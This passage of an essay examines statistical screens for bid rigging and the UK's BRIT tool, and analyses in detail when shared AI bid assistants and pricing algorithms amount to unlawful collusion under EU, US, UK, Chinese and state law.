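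Following each firm across tenders also helps, and raised accuracy in Finland from 76% to nearly 90%. *A Machine Learning Approach for Flagging Incomplete Bid-rigging Cartels* (2020) explains that when a ring faces outside competition, the outsiders' honest bids make collusion harder to detect with screens that use all the bids in a tender. Imhof and Wallimann (2021), in *Detecting bid-rigging coalitions in different countries and auction formats*, therefore calculated screens for groups of bidders within each tender, and classified 90% of the groups correctly in Swiss, Japanese and Italian data. Shared software creates a particular problem for this method, because four clients of one vendor in a field of nine are the sort of tight cluster it searches for.

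All these tests covered a handful of known cartels. Fazekas and colleagues assembled 73 from seven European countries, using public data that mostly lacked the prices of losing bids. Their best program was 84% accurate when the test contracts came from the same cartels as the training contracts. Accuracy fell to about 72% for cartels that were not in the training data, which are the kind an authority would be looking for. A program that labeled every contract "no cartel" would have scored 58%. The four programs they compared wrongly flagged between 35% and 43% of the competitive contracts in the test on new cartels.

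### The UK's tool and the suspicious third

The CMA, the UK competition authority, released its first screening software in 2017, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard's briefing *Detecting bid-rigging through AI and public procurement law implications* (2025). In January 2025 it announced a trial of an AI tool that scans bidding data in bulk, and its chief executive said a pilot with one government department had succeeded, according to another law firm's *CMA unveils AI-powered tool to combat bid-rigging in public procurement* (2025). The tool's successor, described in the 2026 paper, is the Bid Rigging Intelligence Tool (BRIT). The CMA has run pilots with the ministries responsible for pensions, schools and justice, and says the pilots have begun to produce enforcement leads.

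The paper gives no error rates for BRIT, and the OECD observes that authorities rarely disclose how their screens work or how often they succeed. The CMA has a fair reason for withholding details, since they would help firms evade BRIT. Spain's authority reports that its models classify at least 90% of cases correctly. Korea's authority, which has collected bids automatically since 2006 and now covers more than 1,000 public buyers, says its system has helped identify ten cases in the past eight years.

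The CMA's main complaint is that the UK publishes who won each contract but doesn't collect losing bids centrally. Without those bids, an investigator can't calculate a spread or a gap. The CMA asks the government to make buyers keep every bid in machine-readable form.

It also cites a finding that around a third of contracts in seven European countries showed patterns consistent with collusion. The figure comes from Fazekas and colleagues, who applied their program to 3.3 million contracts and counted those it gave a probability of collusion above 64%. But the program was trained on data in which 42% of contracts came from cartels, and its average score across all 3.3 million was 44%. Such scores depend on the share of cartel contracts in the training data. If only 5% of contracts were rigged, and the scores were otherwise accurate, a score of 64% would correspond to a probability of about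 11%.

The program's error rate is just as troubling. In the test on unfamiliar cartels, the same type of program wrongly flagged 43% of competitive contracts. In the seven countries, the program gave 41% of all contracts a score above 50%. If the two cut-offs were the same, it would have flagged about as many contracts even if those countries had no cartels. Europe's tenders may still contain a great deal of rigging, but we can't tell how much from this figure. The CMA assumes that rigging affects only 2% of the UK's £400 billion of procurement, or 5% at the upper end, and raises prices by 20%. It puts the annual cost at £1 billion to £3.5 billion, though its assumptions give about £1.3 billion to £3.3 billion.

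### Why most flags are wrong

Even a good screen produces mostly false alarms when rigging is uncommon. As a hypothetical example, suppose 50 of 1,000 tenders are rigged and a screen flags 80% of them, or 40. If it also flags 10% of the 950 honest tenders, it adds 95 false alarms, and only about 30% of its 135 flags are correct. If shared assistants make honest bids look more alike and the false alarm rate rises to 25%, the screen produces about 238 false alarms, and only about 14% of its flags are correct. Investigators then have about twice as many flagged tenders to review, but only the same 40 are rigged.

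The usual remedy is to wait until the screen has flagged a group of firms repeatedly. Suppose that the 1,000 cases are groups of firms, each of which bids in three tenders, and that an authority pursues only the groups flagged in all three. A ring with an 80% chance of being flagged in each tender has a 51% chance of being flagged in all three, so the authority finds about 26 of the 50 rings. An honest group with a 10% chance each time has only a 0.1% chance of being flagged in all three, so the authority pursues about one innocent group. About 96% of the groups it pursues are rings.

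Collecting more tenders helps only if honest groups trip the screen by chance, independently each time. A shared estimating tool trips it for the same reason in every tender. If 15% of the honest groups use software that always narrows the spread of their bids enough to raise a flag, about 143 honest groups are added to the list and the share of real rings falls to 15%. The authority then needs a different kind of evidence, such as who wins the close contests, or information about the software.

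### Asking bidders, and the cartel's excuse

The easiest such information to collect is the name of the product that priced the bid. It is useful mainly for comparisons. If two builders' bids began to move together in the month when both bought the same estimating software, the software is a plausible cause, but not if their bids had already moved together for three years. An authority could also check whether the pattern appears among the product's users elsewhere, including firms a hundred miles apart that have never met.

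Buyers would have to ask every bidder in every tender about its software. The CMA asks officials who suspect rigging not to discuss it with suppliers, since this can tip them off, and a sudden question about software after the bids arrive would do the same. Officials would also need to record the answers alongside the bids so that whoever runs the screen can see them.

Buyers must not clear bidders just because they all name the same tool. If an authority dropped every such case, members of a ring could protect themselves by all subscribing to one tool. Honest users and ring members would give the same truthful answer, so the answer alone can't separate them.

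Firms adapt to screens. Kawai and Nakabayashi tracked Japanese firms after an intervention and compared them with a control group. The firms' bids changed enough to pass the researchers' test for rigging, but other evidence suggested that the firms were still colluding and had only learned to conceal it.

Bid rigging used to take effort to conceal. Huber and colleagues point out that a cartel could defeat their screens by giving every member a realistic losing bid, but that the Swiss and Japanese rings never did this. They fixed the winner's price and let the other members choose their own higher bids. In Japan, typically only the chosen winner estimated what the job would cost.

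A bid assistant removes most of that work. Each member can now produce a proper estimate from its own wages and workload, along with a well-written proposal, and the ring can then add 15% to all the prices. In the first row of the table, this would raise the winning bid from £92,000 to £105,800. The spread would still be 8.8% and the normalised gap 0.7, and the losing bids would still follow the firms' costs, as they would in a competitive tender. The ring would still fail a comparison of narrow winners and losers if it always protected the same firm in close contests. Otherwise the buyer's best defence is an independent estimate of what the job should cost, but that estimate may not be fully independent if the buyer's engineers use the same software.

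A bidder's excuse that its software set the price is easiest to test against the vendor's records, if the law gives an investigator access to them. If the bidder submitted £118,000 and the log shows that the software recommended £97,000, the log undermines the excuse. A careful ring would enter inflated costs so that the recommendation matched the cover bid. But the firm submitting that bid would then have to explain why its bricklayers cost £31 an hour in the tenders it lost and £24 in the ones it won.

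## When using the same tool counts as an agreement

Competition law punishes firms for agreeing on their bids, but generally not for submitting bids that are merely similar or high. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act covers contracts, combinations and conspiracies that unreasonably restrain trade. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union covers agreements and "concerted practices", in which firms knowingly cooperate without reaching an agreement. Bid rigging is a crime in the United States, and a manager can go to prison for up to ten years. A firm breaks neither law if it works out for itself that its rivals will probably bid high and therefore bids high too.

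There are two main reasons for this. First, competition often produces similar prices, as with the two gardening firms that pay the same wages. Second, a court has to be able to tell a firm what to do differently. A manager can obey an order not to discuss bids with rivals, but an order to ignore what rivals will probably bid would forbid the calculation any sensible firm uses to choose its markup.

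Firms that buy software from the same vendor have each made an agreement with the vendor, but not with their rivals. In a hub-and-spoke arrangement, competitors coordinate through a common supplier or adviser. American lawyers call the understanding among the competitors the "rim", and without one they usually see only separate contracts. Firms rarely put this understanding in writing, so courts have to infer it from circumstances.

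### One adviser, three bids

The closest precedent for a shared AI bid assistant involves a human adviser. Three Latvian companies bid to supply food to kindergartens. One of them, Pārtikas kompānija, hired an outside adviser to help with its bid. According to the law firm Noerr, it didn't know that the same adviser was also preparing the other two bids. The adviser took the prices in Pārtikas's draft and set one rival's bid 5% below them and the other's a further 5% lower. If Pārtikas asked 100, the others asked 95 and 90.25. A screen based on the gap between the lowest bid and the losing bids would not have flagged these bids, because the steps between them are nearly equal.

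Latvia's competition authority fined all three companies, according to Mondaq's *EU Cartel and Horizontal Developments Over the Summer*. A regional court cancelled Pārtikas's fine because it found the company had taken no part in the coordination, and upheld the other two fines. According to Steptoe's *We're Not Together*, the other two companies and the authority then appealed, and Latvia's Supreme Court asked the EU Court of Justice whether a firm is liable for an independent adviser's conduct that it neither authorised nor knew about.

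In *VM Remonts* (July 2016), the Court ruled that a company answers for what its employees do in their jobs, but not automatically for what an independent adviser does, because the adviser is normally a separate business. The client is liable if the adviser was really working under its direction or control, if the client knew about the anticompetitive aim and meant to contribute to it, or if the client could reasonably have foreseen what its competitors and the adviser would do and accepted the risk (Global Compliance News, 2016). The Court added that a client doesn't meet the test of knowledge when the adviser secretly uses its prices to fill in competitors' bids.

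The same conditions apply to the earlier example, in which a shared vendor used firm A's draft price to advise firm B. If the vendor had promised to keep clients' data separate, A is in much the same position as Pārtikas and should not be liable. If the vendor's terms disclose that its recommendations draw on other clients' current prices, both firms could have foreseen the result and arguably accepted it by continuing to use the tool. The difficult case is a firm that knows its vendor serves rivals but never asks what happens to the data. Sanchez-Graells, a scholar of procurement law, found the last condition of the Court's test the least satisfactory, and it would understandably worry a small builder that accepted long terms without reading them.

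These conditions determine who is liable once a concerted practice exists. If the vendor recommends a 15% margin to everyone on its own judgement, uses nobody's private data and doesn't aim to keep prices up, there may be no concerted practice for its clients to be liable for. A vendor that does aim to keep prices up can itself be liable. In 2015 the Court upheld fines on AC-Treuhand, a Swiss consultancy that had organised meetings for cartels in products it didn't sell.

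A firm can't use *VM Remonts* to avoid responsibility for its software, though. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors treat a pricing algorithm as under the control of the firm that uses it, much like an employee. So the firm is responsible for the price it submits, and the Court's conditions matter for what the vendor does with the data behind that price.

### Silence after a message

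Six months before *VM Remonts*, the Court decided a case about Lithuanian travel agencies that sold package holidays through a common booking system, E-TURAS. In 2009 the system's administrator sent the agencies a message through it announcing a 3% cap on online discounts, and then built the cap into the software. An agency could still give a bigger discount, but only by taking extra technical steps. Lithuania's competition authority fined the operator and 30 agencies, several of which said they had never read the message.

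The Court held in *Eturas* that sending the message wasn't enough on its own to prove that an agency knew its contents. A national court could presume that the agency knew if other consistent evidence supported this, provided the agency had a fair chance to show otherwise. An agency that knew about the cap and kept quiet could be presumed to have taken part in the coordination. It could rebut this by showing that it had objected to the administrator, reported the matter to the authorities or regularly given discounts above the cap.

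A bid assistant could easily produce similar facts. Suppose a vendor emails every road contractor in a county that the default margin will be 12% from Monday, to "keep pricing healthy". A contractor that reads this and keeps accepting the default risks liability under *Eturas*, even if it never speaks to a rival. If its records show that it changed the margin on most jobs, it has a good defence. An ordinary release note about a better cost model would not raise the same problem, because it does not suggest that clients should price together.

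### Hotels in Las Vegas and Atlantic City

American appeals courts have ruled twice on shared pricing software. Both cases involved Cendyn products that recommend room rates to casino hotels. In August 2025, the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of a lawsuit by Las Vegas hotel guests in *Gibson v. Cendyn Group*. The guests had originally alleged that the hotels agreed among themselves to use the software and follow its recommendations, but on appeal they dropped that claim and argued instead that the hotels' separate licences, taken together, had raised prices.

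The judges saw the licences as ordinary sales contracts that left every hotel free to compete. They compared Cendyn to a market research firm that tells several hotels that gamblers like to sleep late. All the hotels might offer late check-out and charge for it, but each would have as much reason to compete for guests as before. A rule against this would force hotels to avoid any adviser their competitors had already hired, even the best one.

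The court left open whether its analysis would change if Cendyn had shared each hotel's confidential information with the others, which the guests had not alleged. Hotels would break the law if they agreed with each other to follow recommendations, even non-binding ones. The judges contrasted the case with a 1960 ruling against Californian car dealers, whose association circulated a price list as an agreed starting point for sales. A trade association whose members agreed to start from one bid assistant's default margin would closely resemble those dealers, however often the members adjusted it. The court also didn't decide whether a firm restrains trade if it hands its pricing over completely to a third party, which will matter if firms let agents submit bids without a person's approval.

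The Supreme Court declined to review *Gibson* in April 2026. In July the Third Circuit, which covers New Jersey, revived *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment*, a similar lawsuit against six casino hotels in Atlantic City. A lower court had dismissed it for lack of a rim (an agreement among the hotels themselves), partly because the hotels had adopted the software at different times over 14 years.

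| | Las Vegas | Atlantic City |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement among the hotels | Claim dropped on appeal | Alleged |
| Rivals' private data used in recommendations | Not alleged | Alleged |
| Share of recommendations accepted | About 90% | About 90% |
| Overriding a recommendation | Needs permission within the software | Allegedly for extreme circumstances only, and scored |
| Result | Dismissal upheld | Lawsuit revived |

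According to Goerlich, Powell and colleagues (2026), in *Third Circuit Reinstates Algorithmic Price-Fixing Claims Against Casino-Hotels*, the Third Circuit gave weight to allegations that each hotel understood that the software used its rivals' private data, and that the hotels nearly always took its advice. The court also pointed to the hotels' financial difficulties, which gave them a motive, and to their failure to undercut each other. The guests didn't have to explain how the algorithm worked. The court made no finding about what the software does, so the guests still have to prove their allegations.

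Lawyers disagree about whether the two rulings conflict. Goerlich and colleagues see an arguable split that could interest the Supreme Court. Arnold & Porter's *Leaving Las Vegas* (2026) says the rulings can largely be reconciled because the Atlantic City guests alleged the facts that the Las Vegas guests had left out, and this seems the better reading. Holland & Knight (2026) sees an emerging consensus among courts that claims of an agreement can survive if the vendor pooled competitors' private data, and otherwise fail.

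The most useful passage for bidders in the Atlantic City ruling, as Arnold & Porter reports it, distinguishes the hotels' software from competitors' use of identical spreadsheets or pricing formulas. Two builders who ask the same chatbot what margin to charge are much closer to competitors using the same spreadsheet. They are closer to the hotels if their vendor uses each one's draft price in the other's recommendation. Scoring estimators on how rarely they change the assistant's price would increase the legal risk.

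### What RealPage had to change

The federal case against RealPage, the rent-setting company, settled before trial, so it produced no ruling on when using the same tool counts as an agreement. The Justice Department's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) sets detailed rules for RealPage alone. A North Carolina judge approved the settlement, without any admission by RealPage, in May 2026, according to Dixon's *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit* (2026). The terms last seven years, though the government can end them after four.

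When RealPage's software recommends a rent, it can no longer use private data from other owners' buildings, apart from a narrow exception for buildings with little history. RealPage can train its models on such data only if it is at least 12 months old and doesn't come from a current lease. The models can't distinguish between local markets within a state. RealPage can't discourage clients from overriding a recommendation or reward its own staff for getting clients to accept one. It also can't host discussions of pricing strategy among its users.

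One term bars RealPage from using the same "synthetic" curve for competing owners in the same urban area. These curves, which RealPage sometimes uses, describe how demand responds to price and are made without any client's transactions or other private data. The term therefore restricts sharing a pricing rule even when no private data is shared, and the government didn't have to prove that the landlords had agreed to follow such a rule.

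A bid assistant under the same terms would have to stop using A's draft to advise B and couldn't give every bidder in a county the same invented margin. The 12-month delay would help much less. Landlords sign leases every day, so last year's rents are out of date, but if a town awards its mowing contract every four years, A's losing bid from the last round is still the most recent evidence of how A prices that job.

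In July 2026 the government proposed a settlement with Willow Bridge, a landlord's agent that manages over 240,000 flats. The Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026) sets out two theories. One is that landlords unlawfully shared sensitive information through RealPage. The other is that each landlord agreed with RealPage to align its prices simply by adopting and using the software, knowing the likely effect. This second theory doesn't obviously require a rim (an agreement among the landlords themselves), and it is in tension with *Gibson*. Because of the settlement, no court will test it against Willow Bridge.

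Willow Bridge's terms also show how hard it is to define a pricing tool. The Justice Department's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2026) covers any software or service that generates or recommends rents. It excludes general spreadsheet programs such as Excel but not general chatbots, so a chatbot that suggests a rent would seem to count. Willow Bridge also can't agree with a competing manager, even tacitly, to use a particular product.

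*Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (Strupp, 2026) reports that a Tennessee court approved settlements of nearly $360 million between renters, RealPage and landlords in October 2026. That is about three months of the extra rent that Calder-Wang and Kim estimated. Other cases over the same software continue. Some states argue that RealPage's settlement with the Justice Department doesn't end their own claims, according to Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*. The judge in the District of Columbia's case has cancelled the March 2027 trial date, according to Law360's *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed*.

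### California and New York

Two states have added rules on pricing algorithms to their competition laws. California's Assembly Bill 325 took effect on 1 January 2026 and applies to every industry. It defines a common pricing algorithm as any method that two or more people use and that relies on competitor data to recommend or influence a price. The definition doesn't distinguish private data from public data, so a bid assistant that looks up past awards probably meets it.

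That doesn't make the assistant illegal. California forbids using or distributing such an algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade, which was already unlawful. It also forbids coercing someone into adopting the algorithm's recommended price. The ban on coercion extends the law because it can apply to a vendor that punishes clients for changing a price, even if the clients have no agreement with one another. The law also makes lawsuits easier to start, because a plaintiff has to make an agreement plausible but doesn't have to plead facts that tend to rule out independent decisions.

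New York's law, which took effect on 15 December 2025, is stricter but covers only rented homes. It targets software that collects rents or similar data from several landlords, processes the data and recommends rents or other terms. A landlord that knowingly or recklessly sets rents on such recommendations is treated as having agreed with other landlords not to compete. A similar law for tenders would make investigations simpler, but it would also apply to a small contractor that had bought a pooled price guide only to learn what jobs cost.

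### What a federal bidder certifies

Bidders on US federal contracts can separately break the law by signing a false statement. In the long-standing Certificate of Independent Price Determination, which agencies use mainly for fixed-price contracts, a bidder makes three statements. The first is that it set its prices independently and did not, in order to restrict competition, consult, communicate or agree with a competitor about the prices, the decision to bid or the methods used to calculate the prices. The second is that it has not knowingly disclosed its prices, directly or indirectly, to a competitor before the bids are opened or, in a negotiated purchase, before the award. The third is that it has not tried to induce another firm to bid or stay out in order to restrict competition.

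A bidder's certificate of independence isn't false just because a rival uses the same tool. The vendor isn't a competitor, and a firm that buys software to save time isn't trying to restrict competition. The certificate is false if two bidders agree to use the tool's default margin so as not to undercut each other, because it covers methods of calculation as well as prices.

The statement about disclosure is easier to get wrong because it doesn't depend on the bidder's purpose. If A knows that its vendor uses clients' live drafts to advise other bidders, A has arguably disclosed its price indirectly by typing it into the tool. The word "knowingly" protects a firm whose vendor breaks a promise of confidentiality, but it would give less protection to a firm that had read terms allowing this use and signed them. The long-standing rules let a bidder strike out this statement and explain the disclosure,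 and the agency then decides whether the disclosure was meant to restrict competition or had that effect. No court seems to have applied the certificate to pricing software.

### China's rule on matching documents

Chinese law gives much more weight to the documents themselves. Under Article 40 of the regulations that implement its tendering law, in force since 2012, the authorities treat bidders as having colluded in circumstances that include the same organisation or person preparing their bids, abnormally consistent documents, and prices that differ in a regular pattern. The Latvian bids would have met at least two of these criteria regardless of Pārtikas's ignorance, since one adviser wrote them and the prices fell in steps of 5%.

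Under such a rule, officials don't need evidence of a secret meeting. That made sense when matching documents usually meant that someone had copied, but AI puts honest firms at risk because bidders using the same model can submit similar text without copying. Since their staff prepared the bids separately, it would be a stretch to treat the vendor as the common author, but bids can be "abnormally consistent" without one. An evaluation committee with little time to read the bids is unlikely to know how much similarity is normal. A bidder in China would be wise to keep its drafts, prompts and cost sheets.

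### Disclosure, and the lack of decisions

No court or competition authority appears to have published a decision on whether similar AI-written bids are evidence of collusion. The nearest official rulings concern citations of decisions that don't exist, a common fault in AI-written legal text. In 2025 the US Government Accountability Office, which hears challenges to contract awards, dismissed a company's protests after the company repeatedly included such citations.

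Guidance is more developed than case law, though it mostly deals with accuracy. The Cabinet Office's March 2024 notice, since reissued under the UK's new procurement law, doesn't ban AI in bids and treats a bidder's answer about using it as information that isn't scored. It also advises buyers to stop bidders from training AI on confidential tender documents. In the US, the National Science Foundation encourages grant applicants to say how they used AI, while the National Institutes of Health has since September 2025 refused applications that AI substantially wrote and limited each researcher to six applications a year.

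A buyer that asks which pricing tool each bidder used should keep the answers to itself. If it published that A and B both price with the same product, each would learn that about the other, which would strengthen the case that they could foresee the consequences. A UK buyer also has to be careful about what it infers, because the Procurement Act 2023 lets it exclude a supplier that it considers to have joined an anticompetitive agreement, even if the CMA hasn't ruled. The supplier must have a chance to respond.

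### Harm without an agreement

Shared tools could raise prices without any agreement in the usual sense, as when pricing agents learn not to undercut each other or five firms separately accept the same generous default. *Ruling on Atlantic City Casino Pricing Algorithm is a Warning Shot* (2026), from the American campaign group Economic Liberties, argues that businesses want to use algorithms for conduct that would be illegal if executives did it themselves.

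The American Antitrust Institute, which favours stronger enforcement, asked the Ninth Circuit to rehear *Gibson*, according to *AAI Asks En Banc Ninth Circuit to Reconsider Panel's Algorithmic Collusion Opinion* (2025). Bloomberg Law's *High Court Turns Away Price-Fixing Case Against Vegas Hotels* (2026) explains that the guests' appeal to the Supreme Court asked whether contracts between competing firms and a common pricing vendor are exempt from the "rule of reason". Under that rule, a court weighs a contract's actual harm to competition against its benefits. The guests' request is more modest than a ban on high prices, but granting it would still leave a vendor's clients unsure whether their contracts were lawful until an economist had studied the whole market.

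The objection is old. In 1962 the lawyer Donald Turner argued that firms in a market with few sellers can't help taking each other's reactions into account, and that a court could stop this only by ordering them to behave irrationally or by regulating their prices. Richard Posner replied in 1969 that firms choose to keep prices high, and that the threat of damages could persuade them not to. American courts have mostly sided with Turner. In 1984 one threw out a Federal Trade Commission order against makers of petrol additives, which had separately adopted practices that made it easier to match each other's prices. Posner, by then a judge, wrote in a 2015 case about text-message prices that tacit collusion is not illegal.

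Software weakens Turner's argument somewhat, because a court that can't order a manager not to think about rivals can still order a vendor not to put A's draft price into B's recommendation, and nobody has to bid irrationally to comply. The RealPage terms work this way. They also let a building without a record of its own use data from outside its area for up to two years, as long as no nearby competitor uses the same data. A vendor of bid assistants could easily do the same for a new contractor.

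Liability is most likely to punish ordinary software use if it depends on results. A contractor can't see its rivals' margins before the deadline and often doesn't know what software they use. If a court could fine it because five bids turned out high, its safest choice would be to avoid popular tools, which would be hardest for small firms without their own estimators. On the evidence so far, sharing only a base model does too little harm to justify such liability.

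But penalties don't have to be the same in every case. The CMA can already investigate a whole market and order changes without finding that any firm has broken the law, and Germany gave its competition authority a similar power in 2023. An authority with such powers could make a vendor vary its default margins or drop a clause that discourages overrides, and reserve fines and prison for people who agreed to rig a bid. These investigations are slow and expensive, so an authority might investigate a product used by half the country's road builders but probably wouldn't investigate one shared by three mowing firms.
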